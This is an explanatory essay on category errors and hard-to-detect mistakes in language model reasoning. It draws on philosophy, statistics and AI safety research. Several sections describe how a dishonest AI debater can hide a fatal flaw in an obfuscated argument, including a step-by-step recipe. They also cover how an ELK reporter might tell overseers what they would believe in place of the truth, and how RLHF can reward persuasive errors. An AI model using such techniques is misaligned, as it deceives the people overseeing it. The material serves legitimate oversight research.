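# Undetected category errors in language model reasoning

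## What a category error is and what it means to miss one

A category error treats a thing as if it belonged to a kind it does not belong to. "The number two is blue" is the stock example, because numbers have no colour. Philosophers, who also say "category mistake", have argued about such sentences since the 1930s. The topic now has practical importance because people rely on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for long stretches of reasoning in statistics, law, medicine and mathematics. Few users check every step. A model that wrote "the number two is blue" would do little harm, because everyone would see the error. The harder question is whether a model can make an error of this kind that neither its users nor its designers notice.

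In the strict sense, a category error applies a property or relation to a kind of thing that cannot have it. In the loose sense, it is an inference that substitutes one kind of thing for another without any sign of the change, as when a pupil calculates the area of a field and gives it as the perimeter. "Incoherent inference" is a broader term for reasoning whose steps or conclusions no one could accept all together, even if each seems plausible alone.

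### Ryle's visitor

The label seems to go back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Descartes' myth*, Ryle (1949) describes a foreigner who tours Oxford, sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. His hosts have to explain that the University is the way everything he has already seen is organized, not another institution alongside the others. A child makes the same mistake if he watches the battalions and squadrons of a division march past and then asks when the division is coming.

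These are beginners' mistakes. In the introduction to *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) is more interested in the mistakes of people who use a concept correctly in familiar situations but misplace it when they think abstractly. His John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer in some discussions, yet cannot say why they never meet in the street. As long as Doe thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will think of him as a kind of ghost. Ryle compares such people to parishioners who can find their way around the parish but cannot draw or read a map of it. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, describes Ryle's targets as errors that, once someone points them out, "everybody can scoff at but few can avoid being poisoned by". If that is right, a long record of using a concept correctly is weak evidence that the user, human or not, will avoid misplacing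 it in unfamiliar situations.

The University example may be a poor one. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Category Mistakes*, a later book on the subject, calls it a borderline case because people ordinarily use an institution's name to refer to its location. Recent work mostly starts from clearer examples, such as "the theory of relativity is eating breakfast".

### Why nobody has an agreed definition

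The dictionary definition of a category mistake is assigning to something a quality that only things of another category can properly have. *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that this definition depends on what "properly" means. If it means "truly", then "two is odd" counts as a category mistake, because only odd numbers are truly odd, but the sentence is just false. If it means "grammatically", then "the boys eats" counts as one too, although it is just ungrammatical. Defining category mistakes as grammatical but meaningless sentences avoids both results, but it assumes the disputed theory that category mistakes are meaningless.

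Ryle offered a test instead. Two expressions differ in category if some sentence makes sense with one and is absurd with the other. For example, "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" makes sense, but "Saturday is in bed" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Categories* (2004) reports the best-known objection, from J. J. C. Smart in 1953. "The seat of the chair is hard" makes sense and "the seat of the bed is hard" does not, so the test puts chairs and beds in different categories, and it could apparently do the same to any two words. Bernard Harrison replied that people could start making beds with seats, which would make the second sentence fine, whereas no change could make sense of "Saturday is in bed." His reply helps with Smart's example but still leaves the judgement of absurdity to intuition, and Ryle had ended his 1938 paper by asking what the tests of absurdity were.

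Philosophers disagree more about the theory of category errors than about the cases. Magidor says in an interview with Marshall, *Category Mistakes*, that they differ surprisingly little over which sentences count. Someone counting category errors in a language model's output can therefore recognise the clear cases easily, but can judge the rest only by their resemblance to the clear ones.

### Four accounts of what goes wrong

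Ofra Magidor's 2013 monograph *Category Mistakes* has a chapter on each of four accounts of these errors. According to the first, category mistakes are ungrammatical. Noam Chomsky held this view in 1965. He proposed that the mental dictionary marks each noun with features such as "animate" or "abstract", and that each verb requires certain features of its subject and object. "Admire" requires an animate subject, so "sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. One problem is that the features would have to be very specific. Hebrew has a verb for putting on socks, and using it for gloves is a category mistake, so grammar would need a feature for being a sock. Another problem is that "John said that the number two is green" is an acceptable sentence, while an ungrammatical string stays ungrammatical after "John said that".

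The second account, historically the most popular, says that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless, which fits the first impression they make. But any systematic way of assigning meanings to "the desk is green" and "two is prime" tends to assign one to "two is green" too, and preventing this takes special pleading. Metaphor is another problem for the account, because "the poem is pregnant" conveys something, and on several leading theories of metaphor it can do so only if the sentence also has a literal meaning.

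On the third account, the sentence has a meaning but is neither true nor false. The main objection is a short proof by Timothy Williamson. Suppose "two is green" is neither true nor false. A claim is true exactly when things are as it states, so if "two is green" is not true, then two is not green. A claim is false exactly when things are not as it states, so if "two is green" is not false, then it is not the case that two is not green, which contradicts the first conclusion. Defenders of the account can reject one of these two principles, and some think the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") forces them to do so anyway.

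Magidor defends the fourth account, which treats category mistakes as failed presuppositions. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and "X is green" likewise presupposes that X has a colour. The evidence comes from negations and conditionals. "George hasn't stopped smoking" still presupposes that he used to smoke, and "the number two isn't green" is just as odd as "the number two is green". Most of the oddness disappears when an if-clause states the presupposition first, as in "if numbers have colours, then the number two is green". The account does not explain why category mistakes feel like a group of their own, since "the king of France is bald" also has a failed presupposition but is not a category mistake.

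Magidor adds that "two is green" is simply false. She says that if God told you it had a truth value and asked you to bet on which, you would bet on "false". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts her case about presuppositions but rejects her claim that the sentence is false, because he sees no way to find that out except by stipulating it. The dispute matters less for someone marking a model's answers, since the sentence is defective on all of these views. The presuppositional account suggests why a reader might miss the defect. People check what a text asserts, and on this account the fault lies in what the text takes for granted.

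### Errors that the context hides

"That is green" is a category error if "that" refers to the number two and an ordinary remark if it refers to a pen. The words, grammar and dictionary meanings are the same in both cases, so the example counts against the first two accounts. To detect the error, a reader has to know what "that" refers to.

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jill is thinking about the number two, but everyone in the room assumes she is thinking about a table. Someone says, "The thing Jill is thinking about is green," and it sounds fine to all of them. The speaker has ascribed a colour to a number, which is a category error in the strict sense. The sentence lacks the oddness that usually reveals such errors, because oddness depends on what the people in the conversation believe.

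Category errors can easily occur in ordinary data work. For example, a survey file might have a column headed "region", in which 1 stands for north, 2 for east, 3 for south and 4 for west, and a model summarising the file might report a mean of 2.4 for that column. Regions have no mean, so this is a strict category error of the same type as the blue number. The error is obvious to anyone with the list of codes, but a reader who sees only "mean: 2.4" in a table of forty similar figures has no reason to question it.

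Words whose meaning changes in kind from one use to the next also cause category errors, and Ryle thought most words do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes his remark that "unnoticed systematic ambiguities are a common source of type-confusions" and adapts one of his jokes as an example. The sentence "she came home in a Chevrolet and a flood of tears" doesn't imply that she came home in two things. The mistake is harder to notice when the word is "rate", "risk" or "significance" and the two uses are twenty pages apart.

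A sentence can mix kinds of things without making a category error, though. "The book on the shelf is verbose" is acceptable and may be true, even though "the book on the shelf" seems to refer to a physical copy and "verbose" seems to describe an abstract work. "Lunch, which took place on Tuesday, was delicious" treats lunch as both an event and food. A checker that flagged every such mixture would constantly flag acceptable sentences.

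### What type checking catches

Many programming languages catch a similar kind of error mechanically. The programmer declares the type of each variable (a whole number, a piece of text, a date), and a type checker compares the declarations with the operations before the program runs. It rejects an instruction to divide a date by a surname. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had earlier used a similar idea in logic, sorting classes into a hierarchy of types so that paradoxical expressions, such as the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, became ill-formed. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), a psychological study of nonsense, suggests that the mind may treat a category error much as a program treats a type error, by stopping or by looking for another reading.

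The checker can catch a category error only if the declared types distinguish the categories. If a programmer declares both length and area as plain numbers, a function that should return a perimeter can return an area and pass every check. If the programmer declares them as separate types, the checker rejects the function. Similarly, a program can average the region column if the regions are stored as whole numbers, but not if they are stored as labels.

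Ordinary language does not declare what types of things its words apply to, and attempts to add such declarations have problems. Chomsky's features were one attempt, and the linguist Nicholas Asher has since built a much richer dictionary of types. Magidor's counterexample concerns the word "prime". If we declare that only numbers can be prime, then a mathematician who says that a particular polynomial is prime commits a category mistake, but she plainly does not. If we widen the declaration to all mathematical objects, it fails to exclude "2.145 is prime". Even in formal mathematics, where every term has a type, a statement can pass the type checker and mean something its author did not intend.

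### A swap that experts miss

The best-known category error in the loose sense comes from statistics. Researchers who test whether a drug works usually report a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the drug has no effect. Many readers, including trained researchers, take a p-value of 0.05 to mean that there is a 5% probability that the drug has no effect. They mistake a probability of data given a hypothesis for a probability of the hypothesis given data.

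The two can be far apart. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 80% power, meaning they detect a real effect 80% of the time, and they call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Then 80 of the true hypotheses give significant results, and so do 45 of the 900 false ones (5%), by chance.

| | Effect is real | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
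| Significant | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not significant | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false, whereas the misreading implies at most 5%. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true, the false share of the significant results is 0.05(1 − *t*) / [0.05(1 − *t*) + 0.8*t*]. This is about 6% when half of the hypotheses are true and about 86% when one in a hundred is. The threshold is 0.05 in every case, so it cannot be the probability that a significant finding is false.

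Competent people presumably miss this because nothing about the sentence sounds wrong. Both quantities are probabilities, both concern the same study, and both lie between 0 and 1, so a type checker would treat them as the same type. On the frequentist view, the misreading is a category error in the strict sense, because only repeatable events have probabilities. A hypothesis about a drug is simply true or false, not an event that can be repeated, so it has no probability. Bayesians, who use probability for degrees of belief, see only a swap of one probability for another. Whether an error is strict or loose can thus depend on a theory about which reasonable people disagree.

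### Falsehoods, contradictions and inventions

Most wrong answers are not category errors. "2 + 2 = 5" is false, but it gives a number where a number belongs. Negating it produces a true sentence, whereas negating "the number two is blue" produces one as odd as the original, so negation is a rough test for category errors. A contradiction, such as "London is in England and London is not in England", joins two claims that each make sense alone. An invented fact, which researchers call a hallucination, need not be a category error either. A model that cites a court ruling no court ever gave has still named the right kind of thing.

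People draw some of these distinctions readily. Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked 149 participants to sort phrases such as "baking a cake inside a freezer", which they had written to be impossible, and "baking a cake inside a sigh", which they had written to be inconceivable. Participants called the inconceivable phrases "nonsense" 83% of the time and "impossible" 16% of the time. The opposite mismatch was more common, with participants calling the impossible phrases "nonsense" 24% of the time. Another 50 people rated each event's likelihood from 0 to 100. The impossible events averaged 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2, which was not a statistically detectable difference, so perceived likelihood alone does not explain how people tell them apart.

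Recordings of brain activity do not clearly separate category mistakes from other errors. *Category Mistakes Electrified* (Mankowitz, 2023) reviews experiments on the N400, a change in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a person reads an unexpected word. Dutch readers, who know that their trains are yellow, showed nearly the same response to "the Dutch trains are white", which is false, as to "the Dutch trains are sour", which is a category mistake. Another category mistake, "for breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam", produced a different response, more typical of bad grammar. Mankowitz concludes that either category mistakes have no defect or feel of their own, or this technique cannot test whether they do.

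Schemes for classifying language model errors mostly don't treat category errors as a separate type. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) groups errors under six headings: language or transformation errors, hallucinations, reversed relations, missing information, wrong relations, and wrong entities or values. Category errors have no heading of their own and could fall under several of these. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) comes closer with its scheme for mathematical reasoning. One heading covers computing an area when the problem asks for a perimeter, and another covers using the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference. Both are category errors in the loose sense, while another of its examples, multiplying 3 by 7 and getting 22, is only a calculation mistake. Neither scheme counts category errors separately, so anyone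 who wants the number has to go back to the examples.

### How a language model produces text

Developers build a language model by training it to predict text. The training text, as Hu and colleagues note, typically comes from internet posts, news and books, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this loop specifies what kind of thing each word refers to. The model may still learn a good deal about kinds, because people write about pens and numbers in different ways, and tests can show whether it learns enough to recognise an obvious category error. But what it learns is stored in billions of numerical settings, which nobody can read like a list of types.

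A model with only this training continues a text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating. This rewards what raters approve of, so an error they overlook does not lower an answer's rating, and one that makes the answer more convincing may even raise it. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. They produce it token by token, like the rest of their output, and each new token depends on the text before it, so working through the steps often improves the answer. The chain of thought also gives readers more to check, although it may not accurately record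 the computation behind the answer.

### Who misses the error, and how badly

Designers and users can both catch a model's mistakes. Designers choose the training data and rewards, test the model before release and can examine its internals. Users receive the model's output and rely on it. They include the person who types the question, a company that builds the model into its own product, and the reader of a document someone else wrote with the model's help. Designers have better tools but see almost none of the individual answers, and they seldom know what "that" referred to. Users often know, or could find out, but they have only the text to work from. Neither a designer who never saw the survey nor a user who never opened the list of codes would catch the mean region of 2.4.

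How bad a miss is depends on what it would have taken to avoid it. An error is unnoticed if nobody looked for it, or if somebody looked and did not see it. The mean region is an example, since a minute with the list of codes would expose it. An error is hard to detect if the available checks cannot find it with reasonable effort. For example, an argument of several thousand steps might use "rate" to mean cases per person in the first half and cases per hospital visit in the second, with every step locally sound. A specialist with a free month might find the switch, but hardly anyone will pay for that month. New tools can make such an error easier to find, so whether an error is hard to detect depends on the available checks as well as on the error itself.

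An error is undetectable in principle if no possible check could find it, however much time, money or intelligence went into the search. This is a far stronger claim, and it has to rest on argument. Examples cannot support it in the usual way, because anyone who confirmed that a particular answer contained such an error would have detected it.

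## Arguments about errors that no one could detect

Nobody could give a confirmed example of an undetectable error even if language models made them often, so the lack of examples doesn't refute the claim that such errors occur. The evidence has to be indirect. It can be a statistical estimate of how many errors people missed, based on the ones they found, or an argument about what any check could detect.

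### Estimating errors that nobody saw

The statistical method of capture and recapture comes from counting animals, as El Emam and Laitenberger note in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999). A biologist nets some fish, marks them, releases them and later nets a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

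The same idea works for mistakes in a text. Suppose two reviewers independently read a long answer from a language model. Reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. B therefore found half of the errors that A found. If B also found half of all the errors in the answer, the total is about 30. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain that neither saw.

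*Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) gives the general argument for estimating how many errors two reviewers both missed. Let *M* be the unknown number of errors, and let the reviewers notice each error with probabilities *p* and *q*. On average they find *Mp* and *Mq* errors, with *Mpq* found by both. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives *M*. If the actual counts are *A*, *B* and *C*, the estimated total is *AB*/*C*, and the estimated number that both reviewers missed is (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*)/*C*.

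Polya calls it an essential assumption that the two probabilities are independent. Reviewers with the same blind spots violate it. If the answer in the example also contains 30 errors of a type that neither reviewer can recognise, they appear on neither list, so the estimate stays at 30 when the true total is 60.

Partial blind spots do similar damage. Say there are 100 errors, 50 easy ones that each reviewer catches 80% of the time and 50 hard ones that each catches 20% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 50, and about 34 appear on both lists. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The reviewers have seen 66 errors and believe they missed 8, but they missed 34. In general the method estimates not *M* but

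*M* × *p̄q̄* / (*p̄q̄* + cov(*p*, *q*)),

where *p̄* and *q̄* are the average detection probabilities and the covariance measures how far the same errors are easy for both reviewers. If it is positive, the estimate is too low. If the reviewers have complementary strengths, it is negative and the estimate is too high.

Software engineers have tried capture-recapture on code inspections. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and it could substantially underestimate the number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* reached a similar conclusion from real inspection data. Both recommend versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others, and Chun published one in 2006 for reviewers whose results are correlated. These versions help account for errors that reviewers rarely see,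 but they can't account for errors that no reviewer could see, because those never appear in any reviewer's list.

Two language models may make a poor pair of reviewers, because different models tend to miss the same errors. People may also share a blind spot for category errors, if Magidor is right that the fault lies in what a sentence presupposes.

### Grue and quus

Developers can give a model test questions instead of proofreading its answers. Two well-known philosophical arguments suggest that a perfect score proves less than it seems to.

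Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date. If the date is still in the future, every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two imply different colors for emeralds first examined after the date.

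Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) uses the example of "quus", a rule that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, their past answers fit both rules. When they work out 68 + 57 and say 125, a sceptic can object that they always meant quus by "plus" and should have said 5.

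If a model answers yes or no to a million possible questions and testers check a thousand of them, 2^999,000 different rules fit every answer they checked.

These two examples produce a wrong colour and a wrong number, but it is easy to build a similar one that produces a category error. The rules "average any column of quantities" and "average any column of digits" give the same results for heights, incomes and ages, so a model that had learned the second rule could pass thousands of tests. Given the survey file with numbered regions, however, it would average the region numbers and report a mean region.

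One objection is that rules like grue are far-fetched. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set aside a model that answers correctly "unless the year is 2022", when it says "banana". They expect regularisation, a group of training techniques that favour simpler rules, to eliminate such cases. Goodman argued that which rule is simpler depends on the starting vocabulary. If "bleen" is defined by exchanging green and blue in the definition of grue, someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green". For a neural network, simplicity depends on its architecture and training, which nobody designed to match human concepts. The wrong rule is also sometimes simpler by any standard. "Average any digits" is shorter than the correct rule, which requires knowing what the digits stand for.

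Random sampling is a better defence. If testers draw *n* cases at random from those the model handles in use and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 answers with no errors found, the bound is 0.1%, however strange the model's rule may be, which still allows up to a thousand errors per million answers. This bound no longer holds when the cases change, as they do after Goodman's date, and it assumes that the testers can recognise an error. Exams for people also assume that misunderstandings follow familiar human patterns, which may not be true of models.

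Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that anything about the person, including their thoughts and dispositions, makes it true that they meant plus. Kripke argues that examining a machine doesn't settle the matter either, because whether a calculator that shows 5 has broken down depends on what its designer intended it to compute. Designers of language models don't write down a rule for "mean" or "plus", so the standard has to come from ordinary usage and what the user wanted. If the sceptic is right, there is no fact about which concept the model had all along, but the answer 5 is still wrong for the user who asked for a sum. The sceptical conclusion therefore adds no hidden errors, though it undermines explanations of them that appeal to the concept the model had.

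### Davidson's limit on error

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives a reason to doubt that a model could be wrong about nearly everything without anyone noticing. He argues against the idea that truth is relative to a conceptual scheme, so that different people might organise the world in entirely different ways. According to Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he takes different schemes to be languages that cannot be translated into one another, and argues that we can make no good sense of them.

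An interpreter needs to know what a stranger believes to work out what the stranger's words mean, but she also needs to know what the words mean to work out what the stranger believes. Davidson thinks she can escape this circle only by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true by her own standards and fitting the meanings to that assumption. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar boats that differ in the position of the rear mast. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that he uses "yawl" for ketches, not that he has misjudged where the mast is. An interpreter can identify a mistake only against a large background of agreement, because without it she has no reason to think she has understood the words at all.

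If this is right, a model's output can't consist entirely of category errors and still seem to make sense. But the argument allows any number of isolated errors. A model that gets 999,000 of a million answers right shares plenty of background with its readers and still makes a thousand mistakes. Models acquire that background easily because they learn from human writing.

Charitable interpretation can even hide errors. A reader who sees "mean region: 2.4" and assumes that it must make sense may decide that the regions are numbered by distance from the capital, and so miss a real category error. The reasoning is the same as in deciding that the companion uses "yawl" for ketches.

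Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson confuses what people can interpret with what there is. Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop past those of nine-year-olds. A philosopher among them could argue in Davidson's style that nothing lies beyond their understanding, and would be mistaken, because other people understand relativity and they cannot. If Nagel is right, a model could in theory have concepts that no human could learn, and misapply them. Neither philosopher offers a way to tell whether any actual model does.

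### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

People can sometimes prove that an argument contains an error without being able to say where it is, which partly solves the difficulty of giving an example.

The best-known cases come from research on debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising models on questions too hard for people. Two models defend opposite answers. In each round they narrow the dispute to one part of the argument, until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported trials in which people debated physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

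Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A quick test proves that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it has no factors picks a suitable number *X* and makes two claims: no factor is below *X*, and none is above *X*. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false. If the honest debater could always tell which one to attack, about a thousand correct choices in a row would reveal a factor, but nobody knows how to find one in a reasonable time.

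Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in pure logic. To defend a false statement *F*, choose a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, then assert "*A*" and "if *A* then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody who is unsure about *A* can say which. Next, use two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*, to defend each half in the same way. The defence now has four steps:

| Step | When the step is false |
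|---|---|
| If *B* then *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| If (if *B* then *A*) then *A* | *A* and *B* are both false |
| If *C* then (if *A* then *F*) | *A* and *C* are both true |
| If (if *C* then (if *A* then *F*)) then (if *A* then *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is false |

In every case exactly one step is false, and each step has a one in four chance of being the false one. Twenty rounds of splitting produce 1,048,576 steps, only one of them false. A judge who checked a thousand steps at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

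This is an incoherent inference. Each step on its own is almost certainly true, but nobody can accept all of them and also accept that *F* is false. The bad step could be a category error, such as a single switch from "rate per person" to "rate per hospital visit", but it doesn't have to be.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones, because every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. In one pair of honest arguments from the physics trials, Barnes and Christiano had around 30 claims after laying out less than half of each argument. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

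It is less clear how common such arguments are. Barnes and Christiano concede that the factoring argument doesn't look like an honest proof, so a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They thought a judge couldn't do this with their physics examples, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in them. Barnes later wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the recipe may well fail for arbitrary claims if the debaters' knowledge has a suitable structure.

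### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes an argument. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the main claim into subclaims.
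2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new main claim, and the process repeats until the last round, when human judgement settles the claim that remains.

The prover earns points for predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points for wrong predictions. Each round checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one, and later rounds are worth more points.

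Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the gap falls to about 1 point. The prover earns almost no reward because it cannot show that the estimator's uncertainty is misplaced without finding the flaw.

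Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that limits what it can gain from lying, on average, while using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can win too, but only under two assumptions:

- **Stability.** Small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority vote among them has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% doubt about each step is compatible with certainty that one of them is wrong.
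- **Provability.** The honest prover must be able to answer its own subclaims correctly.

The two models must also have similar abilities and knowledge. Irving says in the discussion of the protocol that a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is safe, but it excludes correct long proofs, which are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and debate the rest. Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She wanted to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and she already knew that a judge could be safe by rejecting both.

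Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They also ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. The same difficulty arises with Polya's proofreaders, because two proofreaders who share a blind spot still look independent.

The main theorem failed in an early version of the proof because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones (the probability of each subclaim taken alone). Three researchers who became co-authors found and fixed the error. As in the misreading of p-values, both quantities are probabilities, but the definition explicitly used the wrong one, so this was a mathematical mistake and not a category error.

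Experiments so far provide little evidence about whether the protocol works in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions and found that the models settled into useless strategies. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But both models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability at all. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports better results with debate in mathematics. Training a single model to win a model judge's approval eventually lowered its true accuracy, and debate reduced the problem. The researchers could measure true accuracy because the tasks had known answers.

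### Translating a model's concepts

A model could also misreport what it represents internally. Christiano and colleagues study this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. The forecast would look just as good if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. But a predictor that correctly forecasts the misleading video must in some way represent the tampering. So the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

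The reporter is trained on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would score perfectly on these cases. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond and reports on that. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two always agree in training, because the people are right. They disagree only when the tampering is too clever for people to spot, which is when the answer matters most.

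The human simulator resembles quus but is a much more natural rule for a machine to learn from human answers. It also makes a category error in the loose sense, since it gives a fact about an observer's beliefs in place of a fact about a diamond. Any check that compares its answers with the observer's judgement will mark them as correct.

Christiano and colleagues go through a series of remedies and look for a way each could fail:

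- **Better-informed teachers.** People could tamper with the vault themselves and label the results. The reporter could then learn to simulate a better-informed person, and would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody knows.
- **Adopting the machine's concepts.** People could learn to use whatever model of the world predicts best. It might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", or it might keep the label and change its meaning, which they consider worse if nobody notices.
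- **Favouring simple reporters.** A translator needs only a dictionary, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of human thinking. But if the predictor works with atoms or fields, the dictionary entry for "person in the room" could be longer than the model of human thinking.
- **Favouring fast reporters.** The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They find possible failures here too, but consider this approach more hopeful and leave it open.

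These are worst-case arguments, so a remedy counts as inadequate if it fails in any possible case, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues think existing language models may mostly use human concepts, and they don't know whether mismatched concepts account for 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

*core assumptions of elk* argues that the set-up assumes some overlap between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If nothing in the predictor corresponded to a diamond, there might be no natural difference between translating and simulating, and the problem would have no solution. This is close to Davidson's point that interpretation needs common ground. *Is ELK enough?* argues that even a direct translator might not be enough, because with some reasonable predictors it would answer "yes" no matter where the diamond was.

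The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal from a contest for solutions. The proposal is to reward the reporter for answering differently in two situations with the same video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it. A human simulator would give the same answer in both. However, a reporter might also earn the reward by changing its answers in response to some irrelevant detail.

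Some experimental evidence suggests that translation can be easy. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple statistical readings of the models' middle layers still usually recovered the correct answer. But the researchers could check these readings because they had introduced the errors themselves and knew the right answers, which nobody would know in the case of the vault.

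### How far each argument goes

Capture and recapture is evidence only of unnoticed errors, ones that reviewers like these could have found and happened to miss.

Grue and quus support the same grade, and they support "hard to detect" when the error is rarely triggered. For every finite set of tests, some mistaken rule passes them all. That doesn't mean any mistaken rule passes every possible test. Quus, for example, fails on 68 + 57.

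Obfuscated arguments give the strongest reason to think some errors are hard to detect, because people can know that an argument contains a flaw and still not have enough time to find it. With unlimited time, someone could find it by reading every step or, if the argument depends on factoring a large number, by factoring it. Prover-estimator debate doesn't make the flaw easier to find, but under the right conditions it stops a model from benefiting from it.

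The vault example supports the general claim that such errors are hard to detect, and a stronger claim about observers with limited evidence. Someone who has only the video and the reporter's answers may never be able to tell a translator from a simulator, but someone who walks into the vault and tests the diamond can. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only errors about plain facts that people could understand if shown them.

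None of these arguments shows that models make errors that are undetectable in principle. Davidson gives a reason to think such errors could not make up most of what a model says, and Nagel gives a reason to think a few might exist. The computability result on faithful translation, which concerns machine-checked mathematics, limits what any single method can do across all cases, but it doesn't identify an error that every method would miss.

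## Tests of whether models recognise nonsense and apply concepts correctly

Language models have been able to tell obvious category errors from sensible sentences for several years. They are less reliable when a user's question assumes something nonsensical, or when they have to apply a concept they have just defined correctly.

### Obvious category errors

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models trained only to predict words, the oldest being BERT (2018). Each test was a pair of sentences such as "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher". The researchers added up the log probabilities that a model gave the words in each sentence. The model passed if the sensible sentence had the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

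The models tested were better at picking out category errors than sentences that were merely unlikely. A sentence in which a laptop buys something is a category error in the strict sense, because a laptop cannot buy anything. On 128 pairs of sentences where one contained this type of error, the models scored 93% to 98%, and the averaged ratings of human participants scored 100%. On 129 pairs such as "the nanny tutored the boy" and "the boy tutored the nanny", where the odder sentence is mostly just unlikely, the models scored 74% to 84% and people scored 95%.

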